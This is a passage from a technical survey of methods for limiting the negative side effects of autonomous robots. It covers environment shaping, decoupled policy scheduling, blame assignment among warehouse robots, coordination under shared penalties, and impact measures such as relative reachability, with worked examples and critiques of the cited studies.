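The person has a finite list of possible changes, one of which is to leave the room alone. Write $E_\omega$ for the room after a change $\omega$, $C(\omega)$ for the cost of making the change, and $D(\pi,E)$ for the damage that policy $\pi$ does in room $E$. The person picks the change with the highest utility:

$$U_{\pi}(\omega)=D(\pi,E)-D(\pi,E_\omega)-C(\omega)$$

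The effort of moving furniture has to be measured in the same units as the damage. Someone therefore has to decide how much dirt is as bad as a given amount of effort, though nobody has to weigh dirt against minutes. If the robot makes the same delivery every day, the person can spread the effort over many deliveries.

Each party has a tolerance. The person makes a change only if the damage exceeds a threshold $\delta_D$. The robot has a slack $\delta_A$, which limits how much longer its best plan may take in the changed room:

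$$V_T^{*}(s_0\mid E_\omega)\le V_T^{*}(s_0\mid E_0)+\delta_A$$

A lexicographic planner uses its slack to avoid damage. Here, the robot always takes the fastest route the room allows, and the slack only limits how much the person may slow it down.

The robot and the person share a file describing the room, such as a map, and some sample trajectories of the robot's current policy. The robot never receives the damage penalties. The person never sees the robot's model, but knows the robot's task and roughly what it can do. The person is not allowed to move the start or the goal.

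Sample trajectories are easier to share than a whole policy, which can be very large, but they can miss possible outcomes. If a box slides onto the rug in one delivery out of ten, there is a 59% chance that five independent sample deliveries will all miss it.

### How the robot and the person take turns

The algorithm alternates between planning and changing the room:

1. The robot plans for the original room and shows the person some trajectories.
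2. The person infers the policy from them and estimates the damage. If it is the lowest so far, the person records the current room as the best.
3. If the damage is within $\delta_D$, the process stops.
4. Otherwise, the person picks the untested change with the highest utility. If leaving the room alone scores highest, the process stops.
5. The person tries the change on the original room, and the robot replans. If the robot can finish within its slack, it shows new trajectories. If not, the person undoes the change. Either way, they return to step 2.

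At the end, the person keeps the best of the recorded rooms. Every test starts from the original room, so the person can combine two changes, such as moving a table and removing a rug, only if the list includes that combination. A person willing to test only a few changes can first shorten the list. When two changes lead to similar rooms, the person drops the one that takes more effort.

Saisubramanian and colleagues define three standards for shaping. Shaping is admissible if the robot can still finish within its slack and the damage is no higher than in the original room. It is proper if it is admissible and brings the damage within $\delta_D$. It is robust if every policy within the robot's slack keeps the damage within $\delta_D$.

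In the three-route example, with no damage tolerated, four possible changes compare as follows:

| Change | Robot's new route | Slack needed | Standard met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the rug with a protective sheet | Straight: 10 minutes, no damage | None | Robust |
| Move the rug onto the way around | Straight: 10 minutes, no damage | None | Proper, and robust if the slack is under 5 minutes |
| Close off the whole rug | Around: 15 minutes, no damage | 5 minutes | Robust |
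| Stand a chair in the middle of the rug | Edge: 12 minutes, 2 units | 2 minutes | Admissible only |

The algorithm guarantees admissible shaping, because it records a new room only if the robot can finish within its slack and the damage has fallen. It doesn't guarantee proper shaping, because there may be no change on the list that reduces the damage enough, or the only one that does may cost more than the damage it prevents. The proof in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* assumes that the person knows the robot's exact policy. A person who has only a few sample trajectories could misjudge the damage and keep a room that is worse than the original.

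### Changes that leave the robot's plan alone

Covering the rug and closing it off both keep it clean. Closing it off adds 5 minutes to every delivery, but covering it adds no time because the robot keeps its old plan. Saisubramanian and colleagues call a change "policy-preserving" if the robot can keep its plan, and they give a condition that guarantees this.

Let $F_P$ be the features of the room that affect the robot's policy, and let $F_D$ be the features that the person alters. The change is policy-preserving if the two sets don't overlap:

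$$F_D\cap F_P=\varnothing$$

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the sets don't overlap, but the robot's policy still changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. The robot always computes an optimal policy and breaks ties the same way, so the same values of the features in $F_P$ lead to the same policy. At least one of those features must therefore have changed, but the person didn't alter any of them, which is a contradiction.

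The proof needs the fixed rule for ties. Suppose a room has two corridors that both take 10 minutes, and the person moves a rug from the left corridor to the right one. A robot that always prefers the left corridor will now keep the rug clean, but one that picks between equally fast routes at random will dirty it on half its deliveries, even though the person changed nothing that affects the task. The robot could also dirty the rug if its software considers routes in the order they appear in the map file, and editing the file changes that order. A protective sheet avoids this problem because it makes both corridors harmless.

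The condition nearly restates its conclusion, since any consistent planner will return the same answer if none of its relevant inputs change. The hard part is finding out which features belong to $F_P$. The person can't look this up because the robot's model is private, and Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell in advance whether a change is policy-preserving. For example, a sheet over the rug looks irrelevant to the task, but a robot that plans around floor friction might change its route.

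The condition also guarantees only that the plan stays the same. If the sheet is slippery and the robot's model ignores friction, the robot will still choose the straight route and predict 10 minutes, but the delivery may take longer. Some changes preserve the policy without meeting the condition. A chair in a corner that the robot never visits changes the map it plans with but not the fastest route.

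Learning from feedback failed because the robot's state leaves something out. The same omission helps here, because the robot can't react to changes in what its model omits.

### A game that both sides can lose

The utility formula assumes that the robot will keep its current policy, but the robot replans after every change. This can lead to a poor result for both. Suppose the robot has 5 minutes of slack and the person tolerates no damage. Standing a chair on the rug costs 1 unit of effort, and covering the rug costs 2.5. The robot currently takes the straight route, so the person calculates

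$$U(\text{chair})=6-0-1=5,\qquad U(\text{sheet})=6-0-2.5=3.5$$

The person tries the chair first, expecting it to prevent all damage by keeping the box from crossing the middle of the rug. But the robot switches to the edge route and does 2 units of damage. Covering the rug would now prevent only those 2 units, so its utility is $2-0-2.5=-0.5$, and the process stops.

The result is a 12-minute delivery with 2 units of damage and 1 unit of effort. Both parties would have been better off with the sheet, because the delivery would have taken 10 minutes and the person's damage and effort would have totaled 2.5 units instead of 3.

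A slack of only 1 minute would have prevented this, because the robot would have had no acceptable plan around the chair, and the person would have undone the change and tried the sheet.

Saisubramanian and colleagues describe the arrangement as a game in which each party makes its best response to the other's latest choice. In this example, no pair of choices is stable if the person counts the chair's cost for every delivery and can remove the chair later. When the chair is in place, the robot goes to the edge, where the chair no longer prevents any damage, so the person removes it. The robot then returns to the straight route, and the person brings the chair back. The algorithm avoids this loop by testing each change only once.

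*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* argues that an equilibrium exists if both players are rational and keep updating their beliefs about each other's payoffs. The argument uses the economist John Harsanyi's method for analyzing games in which players don't know each other's payoffs. But the algorithm doesn't track these beliefs, so the argument doesn't show that taking turns will reach the equilibrium.

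The person could do better by predicting how the robot will respond to each change. In *Learning in Non-Cooperative Configurable Markov Decision Processes*, Ramponi, Metelli and colleagues (2021) study this kind of problem as a leader-follower game. One party, the configurator, picks an environment, and an agent with a different reward responds with its best policy. In their example, a supermarket owner arranges the shelves to increase profit while customers try to leave quickly. The researchers warn that the two parties might not reach an equilibrium if they optimise separately.

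A person who anticipates the robot's response would choose the sheet, because its total cost is 2.5 units and the chair's is 3. A configurator that doesn't know the agent's reward can learn how the agent responds by trying environments and watching what it does. Ramponi and colleagues prove that their method's expected total loss from picking worse environments stays below a fixed limit, however long the learning continues. With a standard trial-and-error method, the loss keeps growing.

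How the agent breaks ties matters here too. Ramponi and colleagues mostly assume that an agent with several equally good policies picks the one that suits the configurator best. In the room with two corridors, the robot would then always take the clean one. A cautious person would assume that it takes the other corridor, and would buy the sheet.

Even perfect anticipation finds only what is best for the person. If the penalty for standing a chair on the rug were 0.3 units, the total would be 2.3, and the person would prefer the chair to the sheet. Every delivery would then take 2 extra minutes, which the person's utility doesn't include.

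### Testing the method on rugs and potholes

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested environment shaping in two simulated settings. One is box-pushing on a 15×15 grid, where each push has a 10% chance of sliding to the right. The robot incurs a penalty of 5 for pushing the box over the rug or knocking over a vase. The person can choose from 24 changes to the environment, including covering the rug, removing it, moving the vase to a corner and blocking access to the area. All of these changes except blocking access are policy-preserving.

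With both tolerances set to zero, the person needed at most five observed trajectories to find a policy-preserving change that avoided the harm, whether or not the robot could have avoided it in the original room. Results were similar when the person considered at most three changes instead of all 24. When the harm was avoidable in the original room, the person tested one or two changes after watching up to 20 trajectories, and six after watching 50 or 100. With the limit of three changes, the person tested three instead of six.

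This was a favourable test, since nearly every change on the list didn't affect the robot's plan. The comparison with learning from feedback also favoured changing the room. With zero slack, a robot that learned to avoid the rug couldn't take a longer route, so it went back to its original plan. The robot's state also didn't include the rug. The experiment shows that changing the room can work where feedback is unlikely to, but not which method is better when both are possible.

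In the driving setting, a car crosses a 25×15 grid with potholes. Driving fast over a pothole incurs a penalty of 2 if it is shallow and 5 if it is deep. The authorities can fill potholes at a cost of 2 each, or lower the speed limit in a zone at a cost of 0.5 for each pothole there. With 25% slack, considering every possible change eliminated the harm after ten observed trajectories. Considering only four changes only reduced the harm.

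Saisubramanian and colleagues chose a slack of 25% because the car can avoid the harm only by slowing down or taking a longer route. Filling the potholes would also prevent the harm, and would need no slack. Lowering the speed limit prevents the same harm for the same potholes, at a cost 1.5 units lower per pothole. The drivers' lost time doesn't count unless it exceeds their slack.

The 2021 paper extends the method to many cars by adding up the harm each one does. It suggests lowering the speed limit on quiet roads and filling the potholes on busy ones. With the costs above, however, the number of cars doesn't affect this choice, because both changes protect every car. Filling potholes would be the better choice only if the lower limit delayed some car beyond its slack.

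In tests with 10 to 300 cars, shaping substantially reduced the harm. One change to a road helps every car that uses it, whereas feedback requires someone to supervise each car. The tests did not cover harm that arises only when several agents' actions combine.

The method also depends on people being willing to make the changes. The 2021 paper surveyed users and analysed 180 valid responses for each of two products. About 74% were willing to put down a protective sheet for a household robot, and 92.5% were willing to install a sensor that slows a self-driving car near potholes. Of those willing, 64% would pay $10 for the sheet (48% of all respondents) and 62% would pay $50 for the sensor (57% of all respondents). These answers concern one-off purchases, so they are weak evidence of whether people would move furniture and watch the robot again after every change.

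### When a changed room causes new problems

The robot has to replan for every change the person tests, which is slow if its model is large. In the worst case, the person tests every change on the list. Replanning would be unnecessary for policy-preserving changes, but the person usually can't identify them without asking the robot to replan. The method also assumes that the person can make every change on the list, but some changes, such as filling a pothole, take equipment and training.

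A permanent change can interfere with later tasks. A chair that keeps the box off the rug today may block the robot when it has to vacuum tomorrow. Saisubramanian and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only robots that repeat the same task. To cover several tasks, the person would have to estimate the slack for each and check every change against all of them.

Even a temporary change can get in the way of other agents. If the person rolls up the rug and leaves it in the hallway, a second robot may have to go around it. The person's utility includes neither robot's delay.

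### Separate policies for the same robot

The side effects can also have their own planner without anyone changing the room. In *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives*, Avni, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) give each objective its own policy, and a scheduler picks which policy controls the robot at each step.

An omega-regular objective is a pass-or-fail condition that a finite-state machine can check on an infinite path. Examples are "never touch the rug", "keep returning to the charger" and "eventually stay out of the hallway". These objectives don't measure amounts, such as minutes or units of damage, so the framework can't express that 2 units of dirt are better than 6.

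Engineers can design each policy without knowing the other objectives. If the charger moves, they replace only the charging policy. Avni and colleagues also want the scheduler to work without information about the map or the objectives, so that engineers don't have to redesign it either.

Alternating between the two policies doesn't work. In a corridor where one policy always heads for the left end and the other for the right, the robot would step left, then right, and never reach either end. Avni and colleagues prove that every scheduler with a fixed pattern fails for some map and some pair of policies. Their scheduler therefore picks a policy at random, always giving each at least some minimum chance. In the corridor, the robot then wanders back and forth and reaches both ends with probability 1.

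It may take a long time, however. If the corridor is ten steps long, the robot can't stand still, and a fair coin decides each step, the robot takes an average of 100 steps instead of 10 to get from one end to the other.

### Why safety comes first

Random scheduling is unsuitable for objectives that a single bad move can ruin. A robot can turn back after going the wrong way in a corridor, but it can't clean a rug it has dirtied. Suppose one policy makes deliveries, another keeps the rug clean, and the first move of each delivery determines whether the robot crosses the rug. If a fair coin decides which policy makes that move, the probability that the rug stays clean through ten deliveries is only 1 in 1,024.

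Avni and colleagues therefore split every objective into a safety part, which says what must never happen, and a liveness part, which says what must eventually happen. They deal with the safety part first. For each policy $j$, let $\chi_j(v)$ be the set of moves from place $v$ that keep its own objective achievable. The other policies send these sets to whichever policy has control, and it must choose a move that is safe for all of them:

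$$\pi_i(v)\in\bigcap_{j}\chi_j(v)$$

In the three-route example, if the rug must never get dirty, the only safe first move leads to the way around. This has the same effect as a cap of zero, with no limit on the delay.

The rule works only if there is always a move that is safe for every objective. At a fork where one policy allows only the left branch and the other only the right, the robot would be stuck. Avni and colleagues rule this out by assuming that whenever each objective is still achievable on its own, all of them are still achievable together. They can then remove the unsafe parts of the map. If the policies achieve the liveness parts of their objectives on what remains, their combination achieves the full objectives with probability 1.

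### Which guarantees hold on which maps

The guarantees for the liveness parts apply to strongly connected graphs, meaning maps on which the robot can get from any place to any other. If a map has a one-way door, one policy could take the robot through it before another policy has reached its target, and that target might then be unreachable.

Even on such maps, random scheduling fails with some sets of policies. For example, a charging policy could wait next to the charger for longer and longer before each visit. It would succeed if it had full control, but the chance that no other policy interrupts its wait can shrink so quickly that the visits eventually stop.

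Avni and colleagues prevent this with conventions, which are rules that every designer agrees to follow before seeing the map or the objectives. The conventions become more demanding as the objectives become more complex:

| Objective | Example | Convention | Information the policy needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | Keep returning to the charger | Limit the expected time to reach the target | The path so far |
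| Co-Büchi | Eventually stay out of the hallway | Guess a route and a final loop, and guess again if another policy departs from it | Also when it had control |
| Parity | Do both | Guess the policy that each of the others follows, and guess again after a conflict | Also which policy had control |

Parity objectives include the other two kinds. They assign a number to each place, and the robot succeeds if the largest number it keeps encountering is even.

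The proof for Büchi objectives relies on a policy having control for several consecutive steps. If the charging policy can always reach the charger within three steps and has control half the time, it gets three moves in a row with probability 1/8 from any point. Over an endless path, this happens again and again.

For co-Büchi objectives, the policies have to settle on the same loop. Each policy guesses a loop that satisfies its own objective and guesses again when another policy makes an unexpected move. They eventually agree with probability 1, and the shared loop satisfies all the objectives.

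In each case, the objectives have to be achievable together. The guarantees also set no deadline, so they don't assure a user that a box will be delivered within 15 minutes. Avni and colleagues think the time their protocol needs to settle will probably grow exponentially with the size of the system.

### Bidding for control

*Auction-Based Scheduling* (2023), an earlier method, uses an auction instead of the random scheduler. Two policies each get a budget, and at each step they bid for the right to choose the next move. A policy can save its budget for the places where control matters most, such as a fork where only one branch leads to its target.

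Each policy comes from solving a game against an opponent who may bid in any way. If both policies can win their games, both objectives are certain to hold, whereas random scheduling achieves them only with probability 1. However, such policies may not exist even when a path satisfies both objectives. According to Avni and colleagues, this is the case for most pairs of co-Büchi objectives.

Avni and colleagues also saw the limit of two objectives as a drawback of auctions, which existed because nobody had studied bidding games with more than two players. Avni and Murra (2026) have since studied such games in *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity*, and give an example in which three policies, each with a budget of one coin, satisfy three objectives.

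Avni and Murra's result again depends on a fixed rule for ties. If every place on the map has a set order of priority among equal bidders, and a similar order for sharing out leftover coins, either a given group of players can force its objective or the remaining players can prevent it. They also construct a four-player game with a less regular rule in which neither side has a winning strategy. Even with a fixed order, working out which side wins is PSPACE-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

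## Several robots with separate tasks and shared side effects

The many-car tests of environment shaping did not cover harm that arises only when several machines act at once. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a warehouse where each robot fetches a shelf, takes it to a counter and brings it back. One robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor bothers nobody, but several at the same time block the corridor for the people who work there. The robots' models omit this blockage because it does not affect the deliveries.

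The robots can plan their deliveries separately, but whether one should stay out of the corridor depends on where the others are. Rustagi and Saisubramanian divide the joint penalty into a private penalty for each robot, so that each can plan alone again.

### When each robot can plan alone

Two conditions do most of the work here. Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues (2004), in *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, define both. Let $s_i$ and $a_i$ be the state and action of robot $i$. Transition independence means that a robot's next state depends only on its own state and action:

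$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P_i(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)$$

The full definition also allows for outside factors, such as the time of day, that affect the robots but that no robot can change. Reward independence means that the total reward is a function of the robots' individual rewards, and that raising one robot's reward never lowers the total. The total is usually a sum, $R(s,a)=\sum_i R_i(s_i,a_i)$.

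With both conditions and a sum of rewards, the value of the joint plan splits into one term per robot:

$$V^{(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)}(s_0)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}V_i^{\pi_i}(s_0)$$

Each term depends on only one robot's policy, so the best individual plans together make the best joint plan. Each robot must also fully observe its own state, and its observations must not depend on the other robots. Ten robots with 100 states each have $10^{20}$ joint states, but ten separate planners handle only 1,000 states in total.

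Transition independence is often an approximation. Becker and colleagues give the example of drones on a map whose squares are a mile wide, where many drones can share a square without interfering. The approximation is less accurate in the warehouse, where two robots carrying large shelves might well get in each other's way in a narrow corridor, so the assumption is weakest where the harm occurs.

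### How one joint penalty ties the plans together

Put two robots in the room with the rug and leave out the edge route. Suppose the rug recovers from one box, but a second box in the same shift leaves 6 units of damage:

| Routes | Total time | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Both over the rug | 20 minutes | 6 units |
| One over, one around | 25 minutes | none |
| Both around | 30 minutes | none |

If the robots cross the rug with probabilities $p$ and $q$, chosen independently, the expected damage is $6pq$, which can't be written as a sum of separate terms for each robot. The first robot adds $6q$ units of expected damage by crossing. If the other robot always crosses, that is 6 units, and at a weight of one minute per unit of damage the first robot should go around. If the other robot never crosses, the added damage is zero and the first robot should cross. It can't choose well without knowing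 the other robot's plan, even though neither robot affects the other's movements or delivery time.

Becker and colleagues show that the problem splits into ordinary MDPs, which standard methods solve efficiently, when all the independence conditions hold, but that adding a joint reward or penalty makes it NP-complete, like the row of rugs and the knapsack. In their example, Mars rovers have overlapping areas. Each rover earns 9 points for collecting data at a certain site, but a second copy is worthless, so the joint reward subtracts 9 points if both collect it.

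The algorithm for two agents finds every policy of one agent that is a best response to some behaviour of the other. It then pairs each of these policies with the other agent's best response to it and keeps the best pair. This pair is an optimal joint plan, but the algorithm can have to consider a very large number of policies.

### Dividing the blame

The method of Rustagi and Saisubramanian, called RECON (Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors), gives up that guarantee in exchange for speed. It works as follows:

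1. Each robot computes the best policy for its own task.
2. A central monitor works out the joint penalty that these policies produce together. If the penalty is within a set tolerance, the process stops.
3. Otherwise, a second central component divides the penalty among the robots according to how much each could have reduced it.
4. Each robot receives its share as a private penalty function.
5. The robots replan separately with lexicographic value iteration, putting the task first and the private penalty second.

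The monitor needs a model of the harm, and this model can come from designers or from human feedback. The robots' only information about the harm is the penalties they receive.

To assign blame to a robot, RECON compares the actual joint state with counterfactual states, which could have occurred instead. It changes only features that the robot controls and that are relevant to the harm, such as the size of its shelf. The robots' positions stay the same, because moving a robot would not show the effect of carrying a large shelf in the corridor. The counterfactual state must also be reachable from the initial state.

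Let $R_N(s)$ be the joint penalty in state $s$, $R_N^*$ the largest joint penalty possible, and $m_i(s)$ the smallest penalty among robot $i$'s counterfactual states. RECON computes an intermediate score $b_i$ and then the blame $B_i$:

$$b_i(s)=\tfrac12\big(R_N^*+\epsilon+R_N(s)-m_i(s)\big),\qquad B_i(s)=\frac{b_i(s)}{\sum_j b_j(s)}\,R_N(s)$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose two robots, A and B, are in the corridor. The penalty is 10 if both shelves are large, 4 if one is large and one is small, and 0 if both are small. Leaving out $\epsilon$, the blame comes to:

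| Situation | Penalty each could have avoided (A, B) | Score (A, B) | Blame (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shelves large | 6, 6 | 8, 8 | 5, 5 |
| Both large, but B has no smaller shelf to carry | 6, 0 | 8, 5 | 6.2, 3.8 |
| A's shelf large, B's small | 4, −6 | 7, 2 | 3.1, 0.9 |

In the last row, B's only alternative is a large shelf, which would raise the penalty from 4 to 10. B has already chosen the better option, so it gets little blame. The shares always add up to the joint penalty, so RECON never counts the same harm twice.

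The term $R_N^*$ keeps blame from becoming negative, but it also makes the shares more equal. In the middle row, B gets 38% of the blame even though it couldn't have done anything about the blockage. The effect grows with the number of robots. If the first row's example also had 23 robots elsewhere in the warehouse whose shelves made no difference, and the largest penalty stayed at 10, the formula applied literally would give each of the two robots in the corridor a blame of 0.61 and each of the other 23 a blame of 0.38. Those 23 would together receive almost 90% of the total.

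### Why blame for the old plan can mislead

Suppose the warehouse has two equally fast corridors, north and south, and both robots initially carry large shelves through the north one. RECON penalizes each robot for doing so. It doesn't penalize either for going south, because neither blocked that corridor under the old plan. Both robots replan, switch to the south corridor and block it instead.

Repeating the whole procedure after each change of plan would take a lot of computing, so Rustagi and Saisubramanian train a model on the blame from the original plan and use it to predict penalties in situations that the robots haven't yet encountered. In the warehouse, the model's inputs are the size of the shelf, its stage of processing and whether the robot is in a narrow corridor. They don't include which corridor it is, so the penalty learned in the north also applies in the south. A second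 version also trains the model on the counterfactual states, such as a small shelf in the same corridor.

But generalising doesn't solve the whole problem, because a private penalty can't encode a rule that lets only one of the robots through. In the rug example, an equal split gives each robot a penalty of 3 for crossing. If both have enough slack, both go around, and the deliveries take 30 minutes in total when 25 would have been enough.

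*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) proves a similar result for maintenance. If a system fails only when both of its components fail, repairing the cheaper one is enough. But when each component has its own agent, and each agent chooses by its own values, both agents repair. QMIX, a common way of combining the agents' values, requires each agent to rank its actions in the same order whatever the others do. It can't represent this system exactly, because repairing is worthwhile for one agent only if the other doesn't repair.

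RECON avoids some of this by letting only part of the fleet replan, starting with the robots assigned the most blame. If only one of the two robots by the rug replans, it goes around while the other still crosses, and the result is the 25-minute plan. Rustagi and Saisubramanian limit the number of robots that replan because updating every robot in a large system is infeasible, but the limit also provides some of the coordination that private penalties can't.

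### Tests with simulated and physical robots

The tests of RECON simulated the warehouse, underwater robots whose chemical samples can harm coral, and a kitchen where robots should keep food away from the garbage bins, with five layouts for each setting. In tests with 25 robots, where the share that replanned ranged from 10% to 100%, RECON could reduce the harm substantially without changing most of the robots' policies. Some harm could remain even when all the robots replanned, because they had to complete their tasks optimally. This requirement also meant that they lost no time to unnecessary detours, as they would with slack.

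In further tests, half the robots replanned and the size of the fleet varied. RECON and its two generalised versions consistently had lower penalties than the three alternatives: the original task policies, the difference reward and the considerate reward. The difference reward scores each robot by how the joint penalty would change if that robot had behaved differently. The considerate reward is a weighted sum of a robot's task reward and a term for the harm attributed to the other robots.

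The lower penalties took more computing. For 100 robots, the average times in minutes were:

| Setting | Considerate reward | Difference reward | RECON | Generalised, with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Kitchen | 121.3 | 174.4 | 205.1 | 288.0 |
| Warehouse | 9.1 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 19.0 |

Time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots, whereas the number of joint states grows exponentially.

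The simulated penalty was logarithmic. For $N$ robots with the same harmful feature, such as a large shelf, it was

$$\beta\log(\alpha N+1)$$

where $\beta$ sets the severity and $\alpha$ the sensitivity to numbers. The aim was for the harm to level off, since an eleventh robot hardly makes a blocked corridor worse. But a logarithm rises fastest at the start. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1$, one robot has a penalty of 0.69 and two have 1.10. For any positive $\alpha$, a lone robot has at least half the penalty of a pair, which contradicts the assumption that robots are harmless alone unless the simulator applies the formula only to groups.

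The physical test has the same weakness. Two small wheeled robots, TurtleBots, made deliveries on a floor with marked spots, and the layout made it impossible to avoid every spot. With the original policies, 40% of the states they encountered were harmful. The share was 39% with the difference reward, 47% with the considerate reward and 10% with generalised RECON. Generalised RECON's result is a large improvement, but a single robot on a marked spot was enough to incur the penalty, so the test provides little evidence about harm that requires both robots.

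### Letting the robots coordinate

Choudhury and colleagues keep the penalty joint in the lexicographic Q-learning method mentioned earlier. In one of their examples, robots push boxes in adjacent rooms, and the noise becomes a nuisance only when neighbours cross a noisy surface at the same time. The total penalty is a sum over small groups of neighbours:

$$R_N(s,a)=\sum_{l}R_l(s_l,a_l)$$

Here $s_l$ and $a_l$ are the states and actions of the robots in group $l$. Each robot discards the actions that lose too much on its own task and sends the rest to its neighbours. The robots then choose the combination of actions with the least expected harm. This is a distributed constraint optimisation problem, in which each agent sets its own variable and the agents together minimise a sum of costs, each of which depends on a few of the variables.

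The robots can now agree that one will cross while the other waits. Choudhury and colleagues point out that several robots may be able to coordinate to avoid harm that a single robot can't. For the same reason, the researchers try a range of slack values instead of using the algorithm that finds the smallest sufficient slack.

The main comparison was with robots that split each group's penalty equally and didn't communicate. With six robots, coordination removed about 60% of the harm and the equal split about 50%. The difference in delay was relatively larger. When each robot could lose up to 100% of its task value, the six coordinating robots used 2.6% of this slack on average, compared with 9.5% for the equal split. With seven robots on larger grids, slack use was 36% with coordination and 46% with the equal split, and coordination removed 90% of the harm.

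To coordinate, the robots have to observe each other's states and exchange messages while they work. One robot in each group also stores a table with a value for every combination of the group's states and actions. A robot on a 5×5 grid, with or without its box, has 50 states. With four actions per robot, a pair needs 40,000 entries and a group of five would need 320 billion. Rustagi and Saisubramanian reject distributed constraint optimisation for large fleets because it becomes intractable. They ran RECON with 100 robots, while Choudhury and colleagues used at most seven, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same problem. For a few robots that can communicate, coordination looks like the better choice.

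A large fleet can coordinate locally if harm arises only between robots that are close together. DeWeese and Qu (2025), in *Thinking Beyond Visibility*, study robots that plan jointly with any others in range, including those they can reach through a chain of neighbours. As the range grows, the loss compared with full coordination shrinks exponentially. With a short range, robots often get stuck because they ignore each other once out of range. Two robots might approach a corridor, detect each other, back away, and approach again. DeWeese and Qu fix this by letting robots remember, or guess, the positions of others outside their range.

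### A hard limit on the corridor

The warehouse manager might prefer a rule to a penalty, such as "never more than one large shelf in the corridor". In *Risk-Aware Conditional Replanning for Globally Constrained Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, de Nijs and Stuckey (2020) prove that finding the best plan under such a shared limit is PSPACE-hard, even when transitions and rewards are independent and each agent uses either one unit of the shared resource or none.

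The proof turns logical puzzles into planning problems. Solving a puzzle means deciding whether some variables can be chosen to make a statement true whatever values the others take, where each choice may depend on the values before it. Each variable has its own agent, which picks the value if the variable is a free choice and tosses a coin if it is not. Limits on the shared resource then check the puzzle's conditions one at a time, and the agents can meet every limit without losing reward only if the free choices can always make the statement true.

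An agent's best action can therefore depend on the states of all the others. If one robot falls behind schedule, another may have to wait outside the corridor, which may change what a third should do. A fixed private penalty can't capture this. The theorem doesn't apply directly to RECON, which ranks the harm below the task and sets no hard limit. But it implies that adding a hard limit would mean giving up a guarantee of the best plan, strict adherence to the limit, or speed on every problem, because no known method provides all three.

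Requiring the limit to hold only on average makes planning tractable, but the robots can then break it at times. If two robots are each in the corridor half the time, independently, the average is one robot, but both are there a quarter of the time. De Nijs and Stuckey start from a plan that meets the limit on average and replan when the next action would break the limit or the estimated risk of breaking it later becomes too high. On small heating-control problems, their method came very close to the optimal reward in a fraction of the time and never broke the limit. It requires the agents to communicate while they work.

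### Rankings that change from place to place

The ranking of objectives can change as a robot moves around, as with the context-dependent planner mentioned earlier. In the warehouse test of *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, a robot's top priority is speed on ordinary floor, avoiding slips on slippery tiles, and not inconveniencing people in narrow corridors with workers. The contexts also have an order of priority, which determines which one applies when a place belongs to more than one.

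The planner computes each context's policy as if that context's ranking of objectives applied everywhere. Combining the policies can therefore trap a robot in a loop, even when either policy alone would deliver its package. Suppose the fastest route goes through a corridor with workers in it. Outside the corridor, the robot follows the policy that puts speed first, so it enters. Inside, it switches to the policy that puts workers first, so it goes back out to take the long way around. Once outside, it follows the speed policy again and re-enters the corridor.

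The planner finds such loops by giving the goal a value of 1 and every other state 0, then passing the value backwards along the combined policy. Any state whose value stays at 0 has no path to the goal under that policy. The planner then keeps the actions of the higher-priority contexts fixed and replans the lowest-priority context involved. If the corridor ranks higher, the robot would still back out of it, so the new policy for the ordinary floor sends the robot around the corridor from the start. If the loop remains, the planner replans with the next context up included.

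This is guaranteed to work only if a policy without such conflicts exists under the given order of contexts. If the corridor were the only way through, the robot would still back out each time, however it replanned on the ordinary floor.

In simulation, the repair step made a clear difference:

| Method | Underwater: goal reached | Warehouse: goal reached | Taxi: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier lexicographic planner, adapted to several contexts | 39% | 28% | 89% |
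| Combined policies, no repair | 88% | 83% | 95% |
| Combined policies, with repair | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With repair, contexts learned from an expert | 97% | 96% | 63% |

The last row had no conflicts either, but a policy counts as conflict-free if it has any chance of reaching the goal. When the planner inferred the wrong context for some states, that chance could be well below 100%. In a test with a TurtleBot, the robot never reached its goal without the repair step.

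*Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, 2025) connects this work with RECON by treating the conditions that lead to joint harm as one more context. However, the loop check covers only one robot's policy. Two robots in different contexts could still hinder each other, for example if one waits at a corridor's exit for the corridor to clear while the other waits inside for the exit to clear. Rustagi lists such conflicts as a problem for future work.

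## Adding side effects to the task with a weight

The methods described so far keep side effects separate from the task. The main alternative adds the two together, as in the weighted sum from Saisubramanian and colleagues' box-pushing comparison. At every step, the planner subtracts $\beta\,d(s_t;s_t')$ from the task reward, where $\beta$ is the weight and $d$ measures how far the current state $s_t$ deviates from a baseline state $s_t'$.

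With a weighted penalty, designers don't have to list the harms. The planner computes $d$ from its own model of the world, so it can penalise a broken vase that no designer thought of, provided the model distinguishes broken vases from whole ones. A penalty is also more flexible than a ban on breaking things. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* points out that a suitable weight makes the penalty outweigh the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking through a vase, but not the large reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

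### Three measures of impact

An obvious measure is whether the agent can still return to its starting state. One broken vase already makes that impossible, so breaking ninety-nine more adds nothing to the penalty. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all the states that the agent might want to reach:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s_t')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s_t';s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

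$R(x;s)$ is the reachability of state $s$ from state $x$. It is 1 if the agent is already at $s$, decreases as the trip gets longer, and is 0 if the agent can't get there.

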